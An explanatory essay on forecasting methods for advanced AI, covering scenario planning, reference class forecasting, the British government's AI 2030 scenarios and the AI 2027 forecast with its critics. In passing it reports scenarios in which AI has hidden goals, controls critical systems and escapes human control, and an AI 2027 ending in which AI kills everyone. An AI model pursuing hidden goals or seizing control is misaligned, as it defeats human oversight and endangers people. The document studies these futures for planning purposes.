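# Scenario planning and the outside view for futures with advanced AI

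## Forecasts, scenarios and the outside view

Scenario planning means writing several contrasting accounts of the future and preparing for more than one of them. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets aside the details of the case at hand and bases the prediction on how similar cases turned out. Companies and governments have used both methods for decades, for questions such as oil prices and the cost of railways. Researchers now apply them to transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on society comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody has yet observed AI having effects on that scale, and specialists disagree by decades about when it will, so forecasts depend heavily on how the forecaster reasons from limited evidence.

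A forecast is a statement about the future that carries a probability, a date or a number, so that somebody can score it later. "There is a 60 per cent chance that Britain has fewer office jobs in 2040 than today" is a forecast. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold. It might describe how British offices emptied during the 2030s, which firms moved first and how the government responded, and its author may or may not attach a probability. If the offices stay full, the forecaster's score suffers. Scenarios are hard to grade because the writer can fairly reply that the story was only one of several.

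### Plausible and probable

People who study the future commonly sort futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable. The scheme goes back to the 1970s, and *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) gives the definitions most useful here. Office work in 2040 again provides examples. A possible future might happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet. For instance, a large company might run with no human staff because someone has discovered how to prove that an AI system will keep to its owners' purposes. A plausible future could happen on our present understanding of the world, such as one where AI systems take over most office tasks and firms cut most of the jobs. A probable future is one that current trends make likely, perhaps one where office workers hand more and more of their tasks to AI systems while many of the jobs survive in altered form. A preferable future is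 one that somebody thinks ought to happen, such as a three-day week at full pay.

Probable futures are a subset of plausible ones, and plausible futures are a subset of possible ones. Preferred futures can fall inside or outside any of these sets. Voros stresses that all these labels are judgements made in the present and can change. People once considered the Moon landing preposterous, then came to expect it, and now it is history. Similarly, an economist who reads the employment figures differently could move the emptied office scenario from plausible to probable without changing the story.

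Many scenario planners judge whether a scenario is plausible but refuse to judge how probable it is. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues argue in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (2025) that a useful scenario is plausible, because planners need scenarios precisely when nobody can judge what is probable. This condition, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes, is usually called deep uncertainty. One of their cases is Unum Ltd, a British insurer that sells employee benefits. Early in 2025 its strategy team wrote down what its executives already assumed, roughly that current trends would continue with moderate disruption from AI. In a workshop, the team then handed out cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates high-skilled jobs and that it displaces workers on a wide scale, and asked groups to work out a sequence of events that could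 lead to each outcome by 2040. The exercise produced two critical uncertainties, or factors that matter greatly and whose course is unknown: whether AI mainly displaces or creates jobs, and how far the government intervenes in the labour market.

Refusing to assign probabilities to scenarios creates a problem for a firm or ministry with a limited budget. It must still decide how much to spend on guarding against each scenario, and it can't rank them by plausibility alone.

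### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

Herman Kahn is usually credited with inventing scenario planning. He was an American strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute founded to advise the US military, and he thought through how a nuclear war might begin and proceed. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, point out that a French school developed at the same time around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. The Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, knew both traditions but insisted instead that scenarios be plausible.

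Wack told the story in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. The first, *Scenarios* (1985), starts with his complaint that forecasts are usually right, and so earn trust in quiet years, but fail at turning points because they assume that tomorrow will resemble today. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

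Shell's own planning system, introduced in 1965, looked six years ahead on the same assumption. Wack's first alternative, tried at Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be scarce or plentiful, and whether France would open its oil market. The four resulting scenarios helped very little, because each pointed to an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. A set of four global scenarios in 1971 got much the same response from top management. Wack concluded that simply listing what one does not know was no use, and that planners first had to separate the uncertainties from the "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges will cause a flood downstream at Benares within days.

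The team applied the idea to oil by asking how large each exporting country's reserves were and how much oil income it could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and useful ways to spend a large income. The governments that could pump far more oil had no good reason to, so the steady growth in supply that Shell's expansion depended on would not come.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. One family began with a supply disruption and followed three responses: leave it to private enterprise, let governments intervene, or do nothing and suffer an energy crisis. The other family described the conditions needed for business as usual. Its "three miracles" scenario required very large finds in every oil province at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. The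 team used this scenario to show managers how much their ordinary expectations already assumed, and did not mean anyone at Shell to believe it.

Shell's planners foresaw the main features of the oil shock of autumn 1973: the shift of power from consumers to producers, the limits on production and the sharp rise in prices. But their 1972 scenarios put the shock in 1975, when a price agreement made in Teheran was due for renegotiation, and it instead followed an embargo. The 1973 scenarios treated the disruption as certain but left open when it would come, how high prices would go and how the players would react. Good scenarios also did not guarantee action. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 set in the months after they saw it.

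Wack was writing about his own work twelve years after the event. Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked at Shell and who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team, found no solid examples, even from the 1970s, of the company anticipating developments better than its competitors. The finding is more damaging because both admire the method. They think its value lies in exposing hidden assumptions and helping a company adapt faster once a crisis begins. Their best evidence comes from 2008. The energy model that Shell had built for its 2007 scenarios did not include the financial crisis or the American shale-gas boom, but the planners had already used it to trace the effects of a deep recession, and they presented recession scenarios to the executive committee within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Wilkinson and Kupers also report that when Shell offered three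 scenarios, managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the team normally offered two.

### The inside view and the outside view

A scenario is persuasive because of its chain of causes, which psychologists have reason to distrust. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, in which people predict from the details and causal workings of the case in front of them and anchor on plans and scenarios. People who take the outside view ignore most of those details and predict from how similar cases ended. Psychologists have also tested in the laboratory whether reading a scenario changes how probable people think it is.

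Their example comes from Daniel Kahneman's own career. In 1976 he was leading a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how other teams that had started from nothing had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. By Kahneman and Lovallo's account, nobody disputed the figures or proposed stopping, and the work took about eight more years.

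The expert had known the record of the other teams, but until somebody asked, he had never connected it with his own estimate, which fell within his team's hopeful range. Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, adds that the education ministry had lost interest by the end and that nobody ever used the textbook. He also warns against making too much of the story, because the close match between the outside view and the result was "surely a fluke" and one man's memory is a poor substitute for a survey. The case for the outside view has to rest on the general claim that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

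Some experimental evidence supports the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts research in which new students expected, on average, to do better than 84 per cent of their peers, which cannot be true of a whole group. When researchers first asked another group of students about their own and their peers' entrance scores, that group's average rating was 20 per cent lower, but still too high.

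### Reference class forecasting in steps

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the outside view into a method for large building projects. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate.

1. Choose the class. It must be broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as a typical minimum.
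2. Find the distribution of outcomes: the extremes, the middle, any clusters. For British road schemes, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects, of which 80 per cent had overrun their budgets by no more than 32 per cent.
3. Place the case. The forecaster makes a judgement about where the new project would fall in that distribution, given what is known about it.
4. Adjust. That judgement is probably too hopeful, so the forecaster pulls it towards the class average, and pulls harder the less reliable such judgements have been.

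*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) contains a worked sum for the last step. Let *r* be the correlation between past guesses and actual results, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). Then:

adjusted estimate = class average + *r* × (own guess − class average)

Suppose a planner guesses that a railway will cost 4 billion dollars, similar railways cost 7 billion on average, and *r* is 0.6. The adjusted estimate is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or 5.2 billion. If *r* were 0, the estimate would be 7 billion regardless of the planner's guess.

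British transport planners used a simpler adjustment. They added a percentage to the budget according to the risk of an overrun they would accept. A motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million if they want no more than a one in five chance of an overrun, and £115 million if they accept an even chance. In 2004, reviewers applied the same approach to a proposed Edinburgh tram line that its promoters had costed at about £320 million. They calculated that it needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. The percentages came from overruns on past projects, which already included the effects of strikes, redesigns and bankruptcies, so the reviewers did not have to imagine any of these. They also did not have to trust the promoters' honesty, which matters wherever people stand to gain from a low estimate.

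Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent, and that a reference class is hard to choose when the technology is new. Both weaknesses bear directly on transformative AI, which is defined by comparison with two events, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That is far fewer than 20 cases. A forecaster can enlarge the class by including lesser technologies, but must then assume that AI is like them, and people dispute whether it is comparable to electricity, for instance.

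### Why a single date is a poor basis for planning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. The term refers to a system's abilities, while "transformative AI" refers to AI's effect on society. A system that its developer keeps in the laboratory may therefore qualify as AGI but change very little outside it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists several other definitions. One requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another measures AI against the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten mental domains, and gives a percentage instead of a threshold. The language model GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%. Some researchers make transformative AI measurable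 by defining it as AI that accelerates economic growth tenfold.

Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about "full automation of labor", which sounds similar, the median was 2116, 69 years later. The answers also change quickly. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median for the first question had been 2060, so a government that planned around that date would soon have had to move it by 13 years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median date for AGI, under a less demanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

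People who give different dates may also be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Still, definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions.

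Consulting the forecasters with the best record cannot settle the matter either. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of forecasts that have come true or failed, but no forecast of AGI has yet resolved in a way that would show whose method works. Skill on questions that resolve within months may not carry over. Sarma and colleagues still find information in the trends in computing power and investment, and in the fact that forecasts from several methods have shifted together towards earlier dates. They advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios are worth preparing for, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability.

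People who think about transformative AI have drawn their scenarios and numbers from four main sources. Some construct scenarios deliberately, as Shell did, from critical uncertainties or a chain of causes. Others turn to history for base rates and the pace of earlier transformations. Others use economic theory to work out what would happen to output and wages if machines could do most work. The fourth source is fiction, which has no method for getting the future right but has sometimes anticipated it, as when novelists explored cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before either became part of ordinary life.

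## The British government's AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises the British government on scientific evidence and long-term planning. In 2023 it wrote five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030, so that officials could test policies against each one. A new set followed in June 2026. GO-Science explains its procedure in enough detail that readers can retrace most of it, and comparing the two sets gives some evidence of how long judgements about plausibility last.

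### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science finished the first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in January 2024 and released it in April 2025. The team worked quickly to have material ready for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and it warns that it may have missed some evidence as a result.

With help from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. For each, the team wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030 that it considered plausible. At the lower end of capability, AI systems respond only when called on, and a human oversees them. At the upper end, an early form of AGI can act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals.

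Two outcomes for each of five factors make 32 combinations. The team narrowed these down using morphological analysis, which meant comparing each outcome with every outcome of the other factors and discarding combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and a vote among the experts helped the team pick the final five, which had to be diverse and interesting.

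Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has four pairs of outcomes, so the team had 40 judgements to make, more than the 32 combinations of all five factors. Going pair by pair therefore saved no labour, but it replaced a hard question, whether five things could all be true at once, with a series of easier ones. In larger exercises it also saves labour. Six factors on a five-point scale make 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of outcomes (15 pairs of factors with 25 pairs of outcomes each).

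Three of the factors are enough to try the method by hand. Access can be open or controlled, systems can be safer or less safe, and use can be higher or lower, which gives 12 pairs of outcomes and eight combinations. The experts singled out five of the 12 pairs as strongly coherent:

- open access with less safe systems, because bad actors can more easily misuse what nobody controls
- open access with lower use, because misuse may turn the public against AI
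- controlled access with higher use, because large companies are better at getting people to adopt technology
- less safe systems with lower use
- safer systems with higher use

The table shows how many of these pairs each combination contains and where the 2023 scenarios fall. Two of the five are missing because they have a middling score for use.

| Access | Safety | Use | Coherent pairs | 2023 scenario |
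|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Less safe | Lower | 3 | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| Controlled | Safer | Higher | 2 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
| Open | Less safe | Higher | 1 | |
| Open | Safer | Lower | 1 | |
| Open | Safer | Higher | 1 | |
| Controlled | Less safe | Higher | 1 | |
| Controlled | Less safe | Lower | 1 | |
| Controlled | Safer | Lower | 0 | AI Disappoints |

GO-Science was right to keep the table's bottom row, although it contains none of the favoured pairs and a strict planner might keep only the top two. In AI Disappoints, AI is fairly safe but has improved so slowly that many people see little reason to use it. That pairing of safety and low use looks odd on its own, but capability, a factor outside the table, explains it. Planners should therefore reject a pair only if no state of the other factors could explain it.

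Each rejected pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, so one wrong judgement at this stage can eliminate a quarter of the futures under consideration. Two rejected pairs remove at most 16 combinations, so the team must have rejected at least three pairs to discard 19 combinations in this way.

### The 2026 revision

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites evidence of rapid progress from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In March 2024, the best systems could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about four minutes, succeeding about half the time. By February 2026, they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same success rate.

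The team kept the five critical uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, labour displacement. This had been part of the use factor, which therefore mixed how widely firms use AI with what happens to jobs. The team also moved shortages of chips and data from the access factor to the capability factor. It rewrote all the evidence and all five narratives, though four of them are recognisably based on earlier ones. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn, for example, and AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy. The team added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. GO-Science describes no second round of elimination, so nobody seems to have made the 375 comparisons that the new framework would require.

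Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each factor. The ends of the scale mark the plausible range for 2030, so a 1 for adoption still means people use AI widely, and a 5 for security still means some malicious use. High scores are good for security and cooperation, but a high score for displacement means AI replaces many workers.

| Scenario | What has happened by 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
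|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows after 2028. Firms give AI little autonomy and the economy gains little. | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, and cyberattacks multiply. | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people still oversee most work. Wages rise. | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
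| Transformation Economy | Equally capable AI replaces many office workers. Profits flow abroad. | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, has hidden goals and controls critical systems. | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

GO-Science's scores are rough (Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in the narrative and a 2 in an annex), but they help show what separates the scenarios. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same technology but differ in how employers use it. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new work.

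Many planners would have used a simpler design, the two-axis set. They pick the two most important uncertainties and write one scenario for each of the four combinations, as Shell's French company did with gas supply and market access. The four scenarios are easy to remember and draw. But on a chart of capability and adoption, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would be in almost the same place, even though they have opposite scores for cooperation and imply very different numbers of people out of work.

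Although the five scenarios vary along six axes, none combines very capable AI with low adoption. In every scenario where capability is 3 or more, adoption is at least 4. The 2023 edition included such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for adoption, but the team merged it into Take-Off. GO-Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if the law, organisational habits or restricted access got in the way. But officials who test a policy against all five scenarios will not test it against that possibility.

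### A Britain that does nothing

Both editions leave out any new policy by the British government, because officials could not isolate the effect of a proposed policy if the scenario already contained a British response. Most of the experts in 2023 thought a good outcome would require government action, so because of this rule the team deliberately wrote no largely favourable scenario that year. GO-Science also says it is implausible that the government will do nothing before 2030, so by its own account none of the 2023 scenarios could come true exactly as written.

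The rule is also hard to keep. Augmented Growth, the most favourable of the 2026 scenarios, depends on a British policy. In it, Britain's allies agree on international safety standards for the most capable systems, and GO-Science says the countries that set them include the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Britain. If an official uses the scenario to test a proposal for joining such standards, Britain will already have joined.

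### Futures that the planners ruled out

The combinations that planners discard show what they consider implausible. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives reasons for discarding some of its own. It presents five scenarios: a plateau in capabilities, dominance by large AI companies, international diplomacy, an arms race and a take-off. The team reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers chose morphological analysis because two axes could not represent so many dimensions.

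Scenario teams discard some futures because of uncertain empirical assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI has not greatly accelerated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise make AI such a high security priority. GO-Science kept a fairly similar future in its Open Frontier scenario, where AI progress slows while the world splits into American and Chinese spheres and conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips. The two teams used the same method but disagreed about whether rivalry requires rapid AI progress, and the method could not settle the disagreement.

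The researchers discarded another combination of outcomes by implicitly assuming that the front-runner would not be Chinese. They held that, without an international agreement, no developer could be a year ahead of all its competitors while America's lead over China was less than a year. As they define the terms, however, both can be true if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone.

The team also dropped futures in which powerful downloadable models circulate without large-scale misuse. The Centre for Future Generations says it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, and that it did not consider the alternative unlikely. A future missing from the set is therefore not necessarily implausible. The team may have left it out because it posed too few problems to be useful, or to keep the list short.

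Judgements of plausibility also change over time. In 2023, GO-Science included superintelligence, reached by an AI system that repeatedly improves itself, among its "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. The 2026 edition has a similar outcome in Take-Off, one of its five main scenarios. In that scenario, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

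### Has AI already passed the lowest level?

Level 1, the lower end of the capability scale, was meant to be the least that officials should expect by 2030. According to GO-Science, AI at this level automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones, and cannot learn continuously once in use. It supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs".

If AI proved a major theorem on its own, it would break that last limit, but this would not show that AI had left level 1 altogether, because the level covers several abilities. AI learns fastest where it gets reliable feedback, and in mathematics a computer can check the answer. GO-Science also treats fields separately. Its level 1 examples of areas where AI outperforms experts are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and it adds mathematics only at level 3. AI could therefore reach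 level 3 in mathematics while level 1 still described its ability to negotiate or to keep learning on the job, a difference that a single capability score cannot express.

GO-Science's own figures suggest that level 1, the lowest, may be set too low for software. At that level, AI in 2030 completes technical tasks that would take an experienced person days. In February 2026, the best systems already completed 12-hour tasks about half the time, and GO-Science cites a trend in which that length doubles roughly every seven months. At that pace, the length would have reached 24 hours, or three working days, by September 2026. But a system that fails half the time is not yet dependable, and GO-Science warns that such results do not measure performance on messier work.

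AI has already passed the lowest capability level in the first edition, which assumed systems that only answered when called on. By June 2026, GO-Science wrote that AI systems already operated with high autonomy. One clear miss and one probable miss are limited evidence, but both set the lowest level too low, so a third edition should probably start higher. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios at level 1, would then need new accounts of the technology. Much of the rest of those scenarios could stay, since a firm may tightly restrict even a very capable system for fear of lawsuits. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high capability and used only the other three.

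### Scenario choice as a search for diversity

GO-Science used a vote to help make its final set of scenarios diverse. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program of the same name that automates the whole task. An analyst describes the present situation, the events that could happen, the conditions each event requires and what each participant wants. The program then searches for chains of events up to a fixed length and returns one chain for each distinct ending it can reach.

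The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, in which the endings differ on whether the oil exporters' cartel holds together and whether there is a war. In one valid chain, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. If the cartel then splits, the program rejects the chain, because a divided cartel could not keep the embargo in force. Morphological analysis could also reject a divided cartel with an embargo, but it describes only end states, so someone still has to write how the world got there.

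Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on past events. For six countries, which form 15 pairs, they started from relations on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. The program returned eight scenarios, and five of the pairs went to war in at least one of them. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, all between pairs from those five. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about 2 per cent of the time. But some pairs were already hostile in 2021, which made war between them more likely, and the researchers published the model after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced which events and motives they included. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the scenarios included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the halts in production that followed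 in January 2024.

Adding up the differences between the six scores of any two British scenarios gives a crude measure of how far apart they are, with a maximum of 24. Slow Burn and Take-Off are furthest apart, at 17, while Transformation Economy and Take-Off are closest, at 8. Someone seeking a more diverse set might replace one of the closest pair with a more distant scenario, such as the missing one in which AI is capable but little used. But three of those eight points concern security, and whether AI remains under human control may matter more to a government than the other five factors combined. Any such search therefore depends on a human judgement about what to count as a difference.

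Abdelwahed and colleagues also require every scenario to be challenging, meaning that it must end differently from what the organisation expects. The program therefore excludes the expected future. In the Shell example, it would never produce a united cartel in a peaceful region, which was Shell's own projection at the time. These scenarios can broaden a planner's thinking, but they are not a list of the most likely outcomes.

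### For and against withholding probabilities

None of these teams says how likely its scenarios are. GO-Science treats the question as outside its scope and argues that more data or calculation can't resolve it under deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it.

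There are good technical reasons not to assign probabilities to the British scenarios. They overlap, and the real future may contain parts of several, so their probabilities would not need to add up to 100 per cent. A scenario detailed enough to be useful is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so the probability of the whole is close to zero. Any figure would also assume that the British government does nothing, which GO-Science does not expect. Probabilities could also change how people use the scenarios. Even without them, Shell's managers tended to settle on the middle scenario of three, and a department told that Take-Off had a 5 per cent chance might skip it, although it is the scenario in which the most could be lost.

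The weakness of the case against assigning probabilities is that planners already judge likelihood. A team that discards a combination as implausible has decided that its probability is too low to consider, without saying how low. GO-Science also writes that AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030 and that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. Readers who are given no odds will supply their own. Progress slows in two of the five scenarios, so a hurried official could easily infer a 40 per cent chance of a slowdown, a figure that nobody at GO-Science has defended.

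A reasonable compromise is to assign probabilities to the measurable parts of each scenario but not to the whole story. In Transformation Economy, downloadable models are about 18 months behind the best closed ones, whereas GO-Science puts the recent gap at around three months. Forecasters can estimate the chance that the gap will exceed a year by 2030 and later check the result. The Centre for Future Generations has gone part of the way by giving each scenario a growth rate for the computing power used in the largest training run, starting from 2.5-fold a year in the plateau and 3.5-fold in the take-off. If the British team had published a probability that AI would produce a major mathematical proof before 2027, officials would know how confident it was in its capability floor, and they could score the forecast at the end of 2026.

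## AI 2027: one detailed path and its grades

GO-Science wrote five futures and gave odds for none of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead wrote one detailed future, with dates and figures, and presented it as a prediction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over programming early in 2027, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a readable story. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Some of the story's dates have now passed, so readers can compare those predictions with what happened.

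### One period at a time

The team wrote the scenario in chronological order, which forces a writer to explain how each situation produces the next. It decided what would happen up to mid-2025, used that as the starting point for the next few months, and continued until it reached an ending. Then it scrapped the draft and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

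AI 2027 has two endings. The team wrote the first by asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular outcome. In that ending, developers keep racing and AI kills everyone. The team also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so it then wrote another branch from roughly the same premises, in which developers slow down and people survive. Including both endings therefore doesn't mean the team thought them equally likely.

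The title gives the authors' most likely year, which was earlier than their medians. Forecasts of when something will happen usually have a long tail, because the event can be decades late but only a few years early. Suppose someone gives AI a 10 per cent chance of taking over programming in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of it happening by the end of that year is only 30 per cent. The total passes 50 per cent in 2029, which is the median.

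When the project began in 2024, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the start of rapid self-improvement was 2027. By publication, it was 2028. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had roughly a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

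Eli Lifland, another co-author, accepts that so much detail makes the story less likely to come true, even if many readers find it more believable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he says specific claims are worth working out even when each is improbable.

### How AI could speed up AI research

The takeoff in the story depends on AI systems getting better at improving AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the story's original models in December 2025, gives the clearest account of this process and divides it into three stages.

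AI systems first take over programming. The group calls a system an Automated Coder if it can replace a company's entire programming staff. Researchers could then build experiments much faster, but the supply of computer chips to run them on would soon limit their progress.

Further gains would have to come from choosing better experiments. The group calls the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results "research taste." A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researcher at this, so the company no longer needs people to do AI research.

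From then on, AI systems design their own successors. Good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. But each improvement also gives the AI better research taste, so it learns more from every experiment. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. If not, progress slows until the company can get more chips. The group's simulations include both outcomes. In December 2025, Lifland thought there was a 30 per cent chance that AI would go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, as it does in the story, and a 60 per cent chance that it would do so within three years.

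### The model behind the date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the process could begin by forecasting the arrival of a "superhuman coder". Such a system could do any programming task that an AI company's best engineer can, at 30 times the speed, and would be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for each human engineer.

Their simpler method extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which GO-Science also cited. METR calls this length a system's time horizon. GO-Science's figures were for a success rate of 50 per cent, but Lifland and Jurkovic used 80 per cent. In March 2025 the best system could do 15-minute tasks at that success rate, and they assumed that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

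The forecast then turns on two judgements. One is how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Lifland chose 10 years, because METR's test tasks are easier than real work of the same length. The other is whether the doublings speed up. Both thought it about as likely as not that they would keep a steady pace, and gave a probability of 40 to 45 per cent to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Taking a working year as 2,000 hours, the dates come out as follows:

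| Time horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 per cent quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

With steady doubling, the stricter requirement delays the date by 28 months. On the faster curve, the delay is only eight months, so the choice of curve can matter more than the definition of success. Lifland and Jurkovic then allowed for the time needed to make the system fast and cheap, and for AI speeding up research in the meantime. Both of their medians were 2027.

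The forecasters preferred a more elaborate method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has compared people with AI systems. They estimated when AI would match the best people on these tasks, then added months for everything the tasks leave out, such as very large programs and work without clear feedback. This gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After considering factors outside both methods, such as geopolitics, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined median of 2033. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

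### titotal's criticism and the reply

The best-known technical criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, mainly attacks the faster curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes a tenth less time, the total is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

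Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, whatever time horizon it starts from. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

The data could not show which curve was right. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two curves to them almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted a time horizon of a few months.

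titotal also found that the published description did not match the code. Lifland and Jurkovic explained how they had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation ignored the fit and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Kokotajlo and Alexander had also shared a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from the model.

The authors paid titotal 500 dollars, conceded several of these points and replied in full in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They corrected the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few small ones they had found themselves. With Lifland's settings, these corrections moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

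The group still defends the faster curve. A time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it does not show that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If each took 3 per cent less, the curve would reach infinity in 2037.

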